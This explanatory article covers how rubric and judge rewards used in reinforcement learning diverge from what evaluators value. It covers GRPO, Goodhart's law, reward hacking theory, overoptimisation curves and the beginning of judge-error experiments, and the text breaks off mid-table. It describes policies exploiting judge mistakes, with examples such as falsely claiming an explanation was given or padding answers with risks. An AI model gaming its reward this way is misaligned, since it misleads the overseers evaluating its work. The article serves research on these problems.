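# How Rubric and Judge Rewards Diverge from What Evaluators Value

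## What is a rubric or judge reward, and what does it stand for?

A judge reward is a score that one language model gives to another model's response, and that developers use to train the model that wrote the response. If the scoring model works from a written list of weighted requirements, the score is a rubric reward. Developers use both for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as advising a patient or writing a short story. They want good responses, and the score is an easily obtained proxy for how good a response is.

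Reinforcement learning uses such scores to change a model. The model in training, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. Each response receives a number, called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. Over a few hundred rounds, these updates change how the policy writes. The reward is the only information about quality that the policy receives, so what it learns depends almost entirely on how the reward is assigned.

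### From answer checkers to rubrics

The most trustworthy reward comes from a program, which can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or run code against tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works very well, but only for a small share of what people ask language models to do. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) points out that exact checks can teach correct answers and formats but ignore qualities like topicality and style.

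In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, annotators compare pairs of responses, developers train a separate reward model to predict the annotators' choices, and that model scores the policy's responses. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to overfit to superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need many human comparisons.

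Developers can also skip the reward model and have an existing language model, called a judge, score each response out of ten. The judge needs no training data of its own, but it has to determine what a good answer contains each time it scores a response, and nobody can see what the score is based on.

A rubric puts that decision in writing instead of leaving it to the judge. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. In the finest-grained rubrics, each criterion is a yes/no question, so the judge decides only whether a response meets it, not how well.

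A program that only checks for the correct final answer can't adequately grade some medical responses. One question in the training set of Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast can harm the patient. A program that searched for "150" would pass a lucky guess, or a response that never told the doctor why the dose is so much lower than the formula's. Science questions that ask for reasoning have the same problem, and a short story has no correct answer to search for.

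### The rubric reward as a formula

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted share of the available points:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as true of the response and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and the term $(1-g_k)$ adds to the reward when the response avoids the fault. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

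The bicarbonate question comes with seven criteria. The table shows four of them, slightly reworded but with the dataset's weights, applied to an imagined response that does the calculation and recommends 150 milliequivalents without explaining why this differs from the calculated amount.

| Criterion | Weight | True of the response? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | 5 | yes | 5 |
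| Recommends about 150 over the first four hours | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Explains that the first dose is deliberately partial, to avoid overcorrection | 4 | no | 0 |
| Recommends the full calculated dose and doesn't mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | no | 1 |

The response earns 11 of 15 points, a score of 0.73. The last row is easy to get wrong because its criterion describes something bad, so a "no" earns the point. Even a blank page scores 1 of 15, because it avoids the fault.

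The choice of weights affects the score. Gunjal and colleagues word their faults positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), which leads to the same arithmetic. But for the weighted sum in their training runs, they set the weights by hand according to each criterion's label, with 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls, their word for faults. With those weights, the response above scores 0.81 instead of 0.73, and the fault makes up a quarter of the available points instead of a fifteenth.

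Other developers score the criteria differently. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a report on a model that searches for sources and writes cited answers, the judge can give half marks. In the Apple checklist work, the judge scores each item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores are averaged. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten. This did better overall than the weighted sum, but it hid how the judge combined the criteria. They also point out that a checkable answer is a special case of the formula, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a program in place of the judge.

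### How a group of scores changes the policy

A training method turns a score such as 0.73 into an update to the policy. The usual method in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Its predecessor needed a second large network to predict the expected reward for a given prompt. GRPO instead uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Each response's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread).

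Suppose the policy writes four responses to the bicarbonate question, and the judge scores them on the four criteria above.

| Response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates, recommends 150, no explanation | 0.73 | +0.43 |
| Calculates, recommends the full 780, no warning | 0.33 | −1.06 |
| Calculates, recommends 150, explains why | 1.00 | +1.43 |
| Calculates, recommends the full 780, mentions the risk | 0.40 | −0.81 |

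The average is 0.62 and the standard deviation 0.27. Training makes the first and third responses more likely and the other two less likely. All four do the calculation, so that criterion provides no training signal here, even though it is worth a third of the points. For the same reason, a judge that scored every response 0.1 too high would leave every advantage unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO users often sample large groups because the signal consists entirely of how a response compares with its peers. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64.

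Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small lead in score the same weight as a large one. If three of four responses tie and the fourth scores higher, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73 whether it leads by 0.3 or by 0.01. So once the policy's responses reliably meet the main criteria, any remaining difference in their scores still produces a full-sized update. That difference could reflect a real improvement, but it could just as easily come from one criterion that the judge misread in one of the four responses.

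The basic version of GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage, so a pointless paragraph in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the good ones. Standard GRPO penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which slows good and bad changes alike.

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, used rubric rewards to train models for medicine and science. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 prompts in each field, with 7.5 criteria per prompt on average. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Compared with a policy trained on the judge's plain score out of ten, the best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice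 science questions.

GPT-4o-mini both provided the training rewards and graded the HealthBench responses, so part of the HealthBench gain could come from the policy learning that judge's habits. The multiple-choice result is much less exposed to this problem, but it is also much smaller. A separate test supports the rubrics more directly. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges of several sizes pairs of answers, one approved by practitioners and one that the researchers had deliberately altered. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

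### Target, rubric and judgement

People often talk about "the rubric score" as if it were one thing. It involves three, and they come apart easily.

The *target* is what the evaluators value, which in the bicarbonate case is an answer that a careful doctor would be glad to have. The *rubric* is the text written to represent the target, with its criteria and weights. The *judgement* is the set of yes and no marks the judge gives a response when applying the rubric. Training makes the judgements more favourable. Whether responses also get closer to the target depends on how well the rubric represents the target and how accurately the judge applies the rubric, and either can fail without the other.

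**Judge error** is a mismatch between the rubric and the judgement. For example, if the first response in the table above had added "then reassess", a careless judge might read that as an explanation of partial dosing and mark the third criterion as met. The score would rise from 0.73 to 1.00, although the answer would hardly be any better. The error is over-crediting when the training judge credits a criterion that a stronger reference judge would mark as unmet.

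The **rubric gap** is a mismatch between the target and the rubric. A response could satisfy all four criteria and also claim that bicarbonate raises the patient's blood potassium, when it tends to lower it. None of these criteria, nor the three left out of the table, covers potassium, so a flawless judge would give this answer full marks.

A rubric can also contain errors. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' science examples, the question is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word appears to be a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and the model that wrote the rubric copied it into a criterion worth 4 of the 25 available points. A chemist might prefer a response that questioned the word, but a judge that applied the criterion literally could well mark that response down.

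If the target could go on the same 0-to-1 scale, the two mismatches would simply add up. Call the score that an error-free judge would give under the same rubric the faithful score. Then:

*score − target = (score − faithful score) + (faithful score − target)*

The first bracket is judge error and the second is the rubric gap. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score more coarsely, into true quality, a bias term and random noise. The bias term includes tendencies such as favoring long answers, and reward hacking occurs when training pressure builds up on that term instead of on true quality. The formula helps explain why noise is the lesser worry, since noise has no consistent direction for a policy to follow. But it has no separate term for the rubric, so the bias term has to include the effect of missing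 criteria as well as judge error. The two problems need different repairs, because a better judge doesn't add aFmissing criterion, such as the one for potassium, to the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish judge error, which they call "verifier failure", from the rubric gap, which they call "rubric-design limitations". Nobody can observe the faithful score or the target directly, so they use stand-ins. They look for judge error by having stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same responses, and for the rubric gap by comparing verdicts from judges with and without the rubric. These judges are also language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe their stand-in as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. Optimisation tends to widen both gaps, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure.

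### Where the rubrics come from, and who trains on them

HealthBench, one of two rubric collections that recur in this research, is a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote its criteria, which Gunjal and colleagues count at about 48,000, or roughly ten per conversation. Each conversation has its own list, and some criteria carry negative weights for faults. Because doctors wrote the criteria, researchers often use HealthBench as an outside check on policies trained on something else, although it is still a rubric that a model applies.

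In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used models to build rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and general chat. Several models, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, draft criteria while referring to an actual response, to keep the criteria from being generic. A model then merges the drafts into one list. Finally, a model studies two high-scoring responses and adds harder criteria. For example, a check on whether code is correct becomes a check on whether it handles edge cases efficiently. Medical and writing prompts average more than 30 criteria each. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical and science data from RubricHub in which every weight is positive, so the second sum in the reward formula is empty.

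After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on these rubrics, its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 they cite for GPT-5, a far stronger model by most other measures. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with checkable answers, the trained model scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7. The smaller model has probably learned a good deal about what medical rubrics reward, but it is harder to tell from these scores how much it has learned about medicine.

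Several other developers reported such training in 2025 and 2026. *DR Tulu* describes rubric rewards for long research answers. In the Apple checklist work, researchers produced 130,000 instructions with checklists, used the scores to pick the better of two responses, and trained on those pairs with a simpler method than GRPO. Li and colleagues also class Baichuan-M2 and Rubicon, two models of around 30 billion parameters, as rubric-based in their comparison table. All of these models are open or fairly small. The reports contain little information about how much OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rely on rubric rewards for their largest models.

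Cost is unlikely to stop anyone from using a judge reward. In a small demonstration, *Autorubric* (2026) took 402 instruction-following prompts, held out a fifth for validation, and trained a model on the rest for 50 steps with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judging cost about $12.

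## Why does optimising a proxy separate it from its target?

A score can track quality well until people start selecting for it. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this sentence in a discussion of how optimisation amplifies small errors in a stated goal. The best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is broader. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits it to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on audits of British universities, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits the modern formulation to a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin.

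Goodhart's law is a warning that optimised proxies can fail, but it doesn't explain how they fail. We therefore can't use it to tell whether a proxy will stay reliable for a thousand training steps or fail after fifty, or whether a failure will merely waste effort or make responses worse.

AI researchers call the resulting behaviour specification gaming, which *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes as following the letter of the instructions but not the intent. In the classic example, a boat in a racing video game was rewarded for its score and learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Nothing had malfunctioned, but the score was a fair stand-in for racing only as long as players collected their points on the way to the finish.

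### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1$ be the average reward a policy earns under the proxy and $J_2$ the average it earns under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

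A proxy is hackable if there is even one pair of policies where moving from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Under the bicarbonate rubric, a policy that always gives the full answer with the false claim about potassium scores 1.00, and one whose only fault is leaving out the explanation of partial dosing scores 0.73. If a careful doctor would prefer the second, the rubric is hackable.

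Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

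The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy scores it 0. Suppose the robot tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. This policy averages 0.5 on both measures, so the proxy ranks it above cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner ranks it below. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, over the set of all randomised policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. A language model is a randomised policy, so practically every rubric is hackable in this sense.

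The result is less alarming than it sounds because the definition covers every possible policy, including ones that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict. For a finite set of policies, such as five finished models a developer must choose between, useful unhackable proxies always exist. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked, citing experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

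*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a policy optimised for the proxy ending up with lower true reward than the policy it started from. This definition is closer to what a developer would worry about, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict than the 2022 definition. The 2024 definition leaves out one case that matters for rubric training, where quality rises and then loses half of that gain while the score continues to climb.

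### Four ways for a proxy to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy splits Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four can occur when a judge provides the reward.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with its goal. The top-scoring response usually owes its score partly to quality and partly to error in the proxy, so it is usually less good than its score suggests. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts and picked the highest-scoring answer each time. Across the whole dataset, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But picking the answers it scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the improvement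 over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

Much of the 0.47 correlation came from differences between prompts, since some had all good answers and others all poor ones. Those differences don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27. GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, so the lower figure is more relevant to training, although Landesberg tested only selection. Besides luck, selection was limited by the judge's coarse scoring, which used only about 20 distinct scores and left two-thirds of the pairs tied.

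*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes responses into a range where the proxy no longer correlates with the target as it did before. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. A criterion such as "mentions the risks of treatment" could fail in the same way. Ordinary answers that mention a risk are probably better than those that don't. But after enough training, the policy may list thirty risks in every answer, so that readers can no longer find the one that matters.

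*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a reward targets a feature that accompanies quality but does not cause it. Suppose a criterion rewards citing a clinical guideline. Doctors who cite guidelines may well give better advice, because they looked something up. A policy can learn to add the citation without doing any equivalent research, which leaves its advice no better than before.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody games the proxy deliberately. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that fooled the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. A text response would do something equivalent if it ended with "as explained above, the first dose is deliberately partial" when nothing above explained it.

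These categories overlap, and the padded list of risks could illustrate at least two of them. Distinguishing them is still useful because they need different fixes. Averaging several judgements, for example, reduces random error, but it doesn't help when every judge wrongly rewards the same citation.

### Is the policy an adversary?

In the taxonomy, adversarial Goodhart involves one party that sets a measure and another that games it to further its own aims. A policy in training can game a judge without having any aims. If a sampled response happens to contain a phrase that the judge over-credits, training makes that phrase more likely. After a few hundred rounds, the policy's responses can look as if they were written by somebody who had studied the judge's weaknesses, because training has in effect searched for them.

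The search only covers what the policy writes, so an exploit that never appears in a sample never earns a reward. But a model that could work out what its judge rewards wouldn't have to find an exploit by chance. Gao and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they wrote that their models weren't powerful enough for adversarial strategies. They warned that their measured trends might break down once models were.

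Their policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so this is no reassurance about current models. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria for RubricHub, and a model that can write a rubric for a prompt can presumably guess much of what a hidden rubric contains. Only experiments can show whether a particular policy does so during training. When judging the risk from a rubric reward, it is safest to assume that the policy will learn any exploit it can stumble on during training, and to treat deliberate gaming as an additional danger.

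### Why noise alone doesn't make quality fall

It is tempting to think that a noisy judge must eventually ruin a policy. The arithmetic gives a different answer. Write the proxy score $U$ as true value $V$ plus an error $X$ that is independent of the value, and let both be normally distributed around zero. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more general version of this identity:

$$E[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}\;u$$

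When both variances equal 1, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 4 has an expected value of 2 and one that scores 6 has an expected value of 3. Only half of any gain in score is a gain in expected value, but a higher score still means a better response on average. If the judge's error has variance 9 instead, the response that scores 4 has an expected value of only 0.4, which is a much smaller gain but still a positive one.

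Picking the best of several responses works the same way. When value and noise have equal variances, the top scorer of 16 responses averages 2.50 in score and 1.25 in value. The top scorer of 1,000 averages 4.58 and 2.29. A perfect judge would pick responses with average values of 1.77 and 3.24, so the noise removes about 29% of the gain in both cases. In this model, the share of the gain that remains equals the correlation between score and value. Landesberg's judge, with a correlation of 0.27, should therefore have kept about 27% of the possible gain, which is not far from the measured 21.0%.

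The result holds even if the judge makes the same mistake every time it reads a given response, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to quality and very large ones are rare enough. So if quality falls while the score rises, as Gao and colleagues observed, at least one of those conditions must have failed, or the score must leave out something that matters.

### Rare, very large errors

Suppose a judge is perfectly accurate except that it adds 10 points to one response in a thousand, regardless of quality. True value is again normal with variance 1. The table shows the average true value of responses scoring above each cut-off.

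| Keep responses scoring above | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.00 |

Raising the cut-off improves the selected responses up to a cut-off of 2. At 4, nearly all the selected responses are of average quality and were misjudged, because truly excellent responses are much rarer than the judge's mistakes. With a flawless judge, the responses above 4 would have an average value of 4.2. Checking random samples would probably miss the problem, since the judge is right 99.9% of the time.

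Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the score's error is independent of value and sufficiently heavy-tailed, and value has a much lighter tail. Then, as the cut-off rises, the average value of the top-scoring responses approaches the average over all responses, which is what picking at random would achieve. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error is independent of value and its tail is light enough, the average value instead grows without limit as the cut-off rises.

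El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends crucially on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

Developers hope that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy will limit such damage. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they diverge. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty doesn't help against heavy-tailed errors, because policies can then, in theory, reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift. Suppose the mistake in the example added 1,000 points instead of 10. A policy could make the misjudged responses ten times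 as common, 1% of its output instead of 0.1%, and its average score would rise by 9. The drift would be only about 0.014 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural). With the same drift, real improvement could raise the average value by at most 0.17.

To see how far this applies to real judges, Kwa and colleagues looked at the score distributions of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found no scores large enough to produce the catastrophic case, although no search could cover all possible sequences.

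A rubric reward always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. But optimising a rubric reward can still select mostly poor responses. In the table above, the average value starts to rise again at very high cut-offs because a misjudgement adds at most 10 points, so a response must also be good to score 12. A rubric has no scores above 1 that only good responses can reach. If a misreading can lift a poor response from 0.3 to 1.0, and true perfect scores are rarer than misreadings, most of the perfect scores will belong to poor responses.

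### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues found that quality falls when a proxy reward is optimised far enough. Kwa and colleagues found that rewards were light-tailed in the open reward models they tested, which shouldn't cause a fall if error and value are independent. They conclude that the independence assumption probably fails, but leave open the possibility that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues studied had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open models.

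Kwa and colleagues give a small example of how harm can arise when a judge's error depends on the quality of the response. The judge is exactly right about very good and very bad responses (more than one standard deviation from the mean) and noisy about mediocre ones, with an error variance of 4. It is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. The highest scores still go mostly to mediocre responses that the judge happened to overrate, because those are the only ones it can overrate. The responses that score above 1 have an average value of about 0.7, and those above 4 only about 0.3. They give the limit for ever higher cut-offs as zero. With their numbers it is actually 1, but in either case the average stops growing with the score.

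Real judges could easily have errors of this sort. A judge may easily recognise when a response explains partial dosing completely or gives no explanation, but have trouble classifying a vague sentence about caution. Training would then reward vague sentences that the judge happens to accept.

### What happens to attributes that the proxy leaves out

Everything so far has concerned errors in a score, but a rubric gap can do harm without any.

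Suppose a writer has ten units of effort to divide between two attributes of a response, completeness and readability. If $a$ units go to completeness and $b$ to readability, the value is $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$, so each extra unit spent on the same attribute adds less value than the one before. The proxy is $\sqrt a$, which measures completeness perfectly and ignores readability.

| Effort (*a*, *b*) | Proxy | Value |
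|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| (3, 7) | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| (5, 5) | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| (8, 2) | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Optimising the proxy improves the response at first, because completeness had been neglected. The value peaks when effort is split evenly, at (5, 5). Moving from there to (10, 0) raises the proxy from 2.24 to 3.16 but cuts the value from 4.47 to 3.16. Most of the loss comes from the last unit of effort, which adds 0.16 to the proxy and removes 0.84 from the value. A developer who stopped at (8, 2) would still have a better response than at the start, so no reward hacking would have occurred yet under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

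*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes and a robot that optimises a proxy containing only some of them. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

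Their main theorem says when this makes the person arbitrarily badly off. It assumes that:

- value rises continuously with every attribute, and the proxy rises continuously with every attribute it includes;
- every attribute uses up a shared, limited resource, so that more of one eventually means less of another;
- the robot optimises the proxy all the way to its best achievable level;
- no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while the value stays above some fixed level.

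Then, however low a level of value we pick, optimisation ends at or below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the square-root example, readability can't fall below zero, so the value never drops below 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration is a recommender system that optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but not content diversity or community well-being. The overall value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below its starting point, whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

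For written responses, the weakest assumption is that criteria compete for a shared resource. Length limits and readers' patience do force trade-offs, and listing thirty risks leaves less room for a clear recommendation. But a correct statement about potassium need not be longer than an incorrect one. A policy that learns more medicine could improve on the rubric's criteria and on unlisted ones at the same time, especially early in training, when it is far from the best it could do.

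The assumption that more is better is also doubtful, since readers want only a limited amount of caution in medical advice. A yes/no criterion gives no extra reward once the response meets it. If all the sampled responses meet every criterion and the judge marks them correctly, GRPO has no differences to reward, and the pressure on unlisted attributes stops. Training runs also usually end long before the proxy reaches its maximum.

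So the theorem doesn't predict that a policy trained on an incomplete rubric will become arbitrarily bad. It still implies pressure against unlisted qualities wherever they compete with listed ones for space, and Mahmoud and colleagues have since looked for such losses in trained policies. The possible harm depends on what the rubric omits, which might be the rhythm of a short story or a warning about a fatal drug interaction in medical advice.

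### Measured overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a developer can optimise against a proxy before quality falls. Collecting human judgements at every level of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and kept a tenth of these for validation. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' responses.

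They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one, with no change to the policy's parameters. The other method was reinforcement learning. The curves use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. For best-of-$n$ the divergence follows from the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so that picking from 1,000 responses corresponds to about 6 nats. The gold scores fitted these two curves, with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method:

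$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

In both curves, $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ determines how quickly the gain erodes. With $a=1$ and $b=0.1$, the first curve has slope $1-0.2d$, so the gold score peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$ and the gain is gone by $d=10$. The second curve peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$. Gao and colleagues warn that this curve probably fails near the origin, where its slope would be infinite.

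The constants in the worked example make the peak easy to find, but they put it too far out to reach by sampling. It sits at $d=5$, or 25 nats, which would take roughly 200 billion responses per prompt. With $b=0.2$, the peak moves to $d=2.5$, which takes about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The formula held over the larger range, so it was a real prediction and not just a flexible fit to the earlier data.

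Larger proxy models had smaller values of $b$, so their gains eroded more slowly. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's. A KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given divergence and worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues thought this could depend on their training settings.

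They cautiously link the constants to the taxonomy. Regressional error would reduce the initial gain, and so show up in $a$. They attribute the downturn, which $b$ captures, mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy moves away from the kind of response the proxy was trained on. This fits Kwa and colleagues' explanation fairly well, because a proxy that overrates unfamiliar and worse responses makes errors that depend on quality.

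These experiments measure the distance between a proxy and the gold model, which is only a stand-in for people. If human labellers prefer answers that merely look right, a gold model trained on their choices will also give those answers high scores, and the curves won't show the error. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

### Later revisions

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. But a plain quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in the formula may not be important.

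Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons in the training data and a permitted KL divergence of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

The reasoning is close to the best-of-$n$ arithmetic above. In the model, quality is normally distributed and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses. The data don't help to choose among other responses, so the gain can't exceed the expected maximum of $2M$ normal draws, which grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$. A small $K$ also limits the gain, because a policy that has barely moved can't have improved much. Letting $K$ grow well beyond $\log M$ brings no further gain in this model and, with an imperfect proxy, risks overoptimisation.

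To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the peak gold score that best-of-$n$ selection reached at any $n$ up to 8,192. The predicted curve explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak scores across model sizes, with and without noise in the labels. A simple logarithm fit nearly as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when its labels were noisy, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that returns from more data diminish quickly. The formula predicts that 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak gold score by only about 40%.

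Aouad and colleagues tested selection and reweighting of sampled responses, but didn't train a policy or use human preferences. These curves all come from learned reward models or preference data, not from a judge that reads a rubric. A prompted judge has no $M$ for developers to increase, and its score is capped, unlike a reward model's. Applying Gao and colleagues' constants, or even their formulas, to rubric rewards would therefore require new measurements.

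## What does a policy learn when its judge makes mistakes?

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI took such measurements in May 2026. They trained a small model on rubric scores from an error-prone judge and, in separate runs, from a more accurate one. Three much stronger models then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. With the error-prone judge, the policy improved for a while, but by the end of training, most of the new credit it earned was credit that none of the three stronger models gave.

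### The training judges and the reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy, the open 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on RubricHub rubrics for either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The policy went through the prompts five times, writing 16 responses of at most 2,000 tokens to each.

Each field had two main runs, one with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B), for four in total. All other settings were identical, so any difference in outcome within a field comes from the judge or from chance.

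The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three different developers. The policy was never trained on the panel's verdicts. The training judges and the panel used identical grading instructions, and each judged all the criteria for a response in a single call.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested several candidate judges on the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each field, comparing each judge's marks with the panel's majority vote.

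| Training judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Over-credits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

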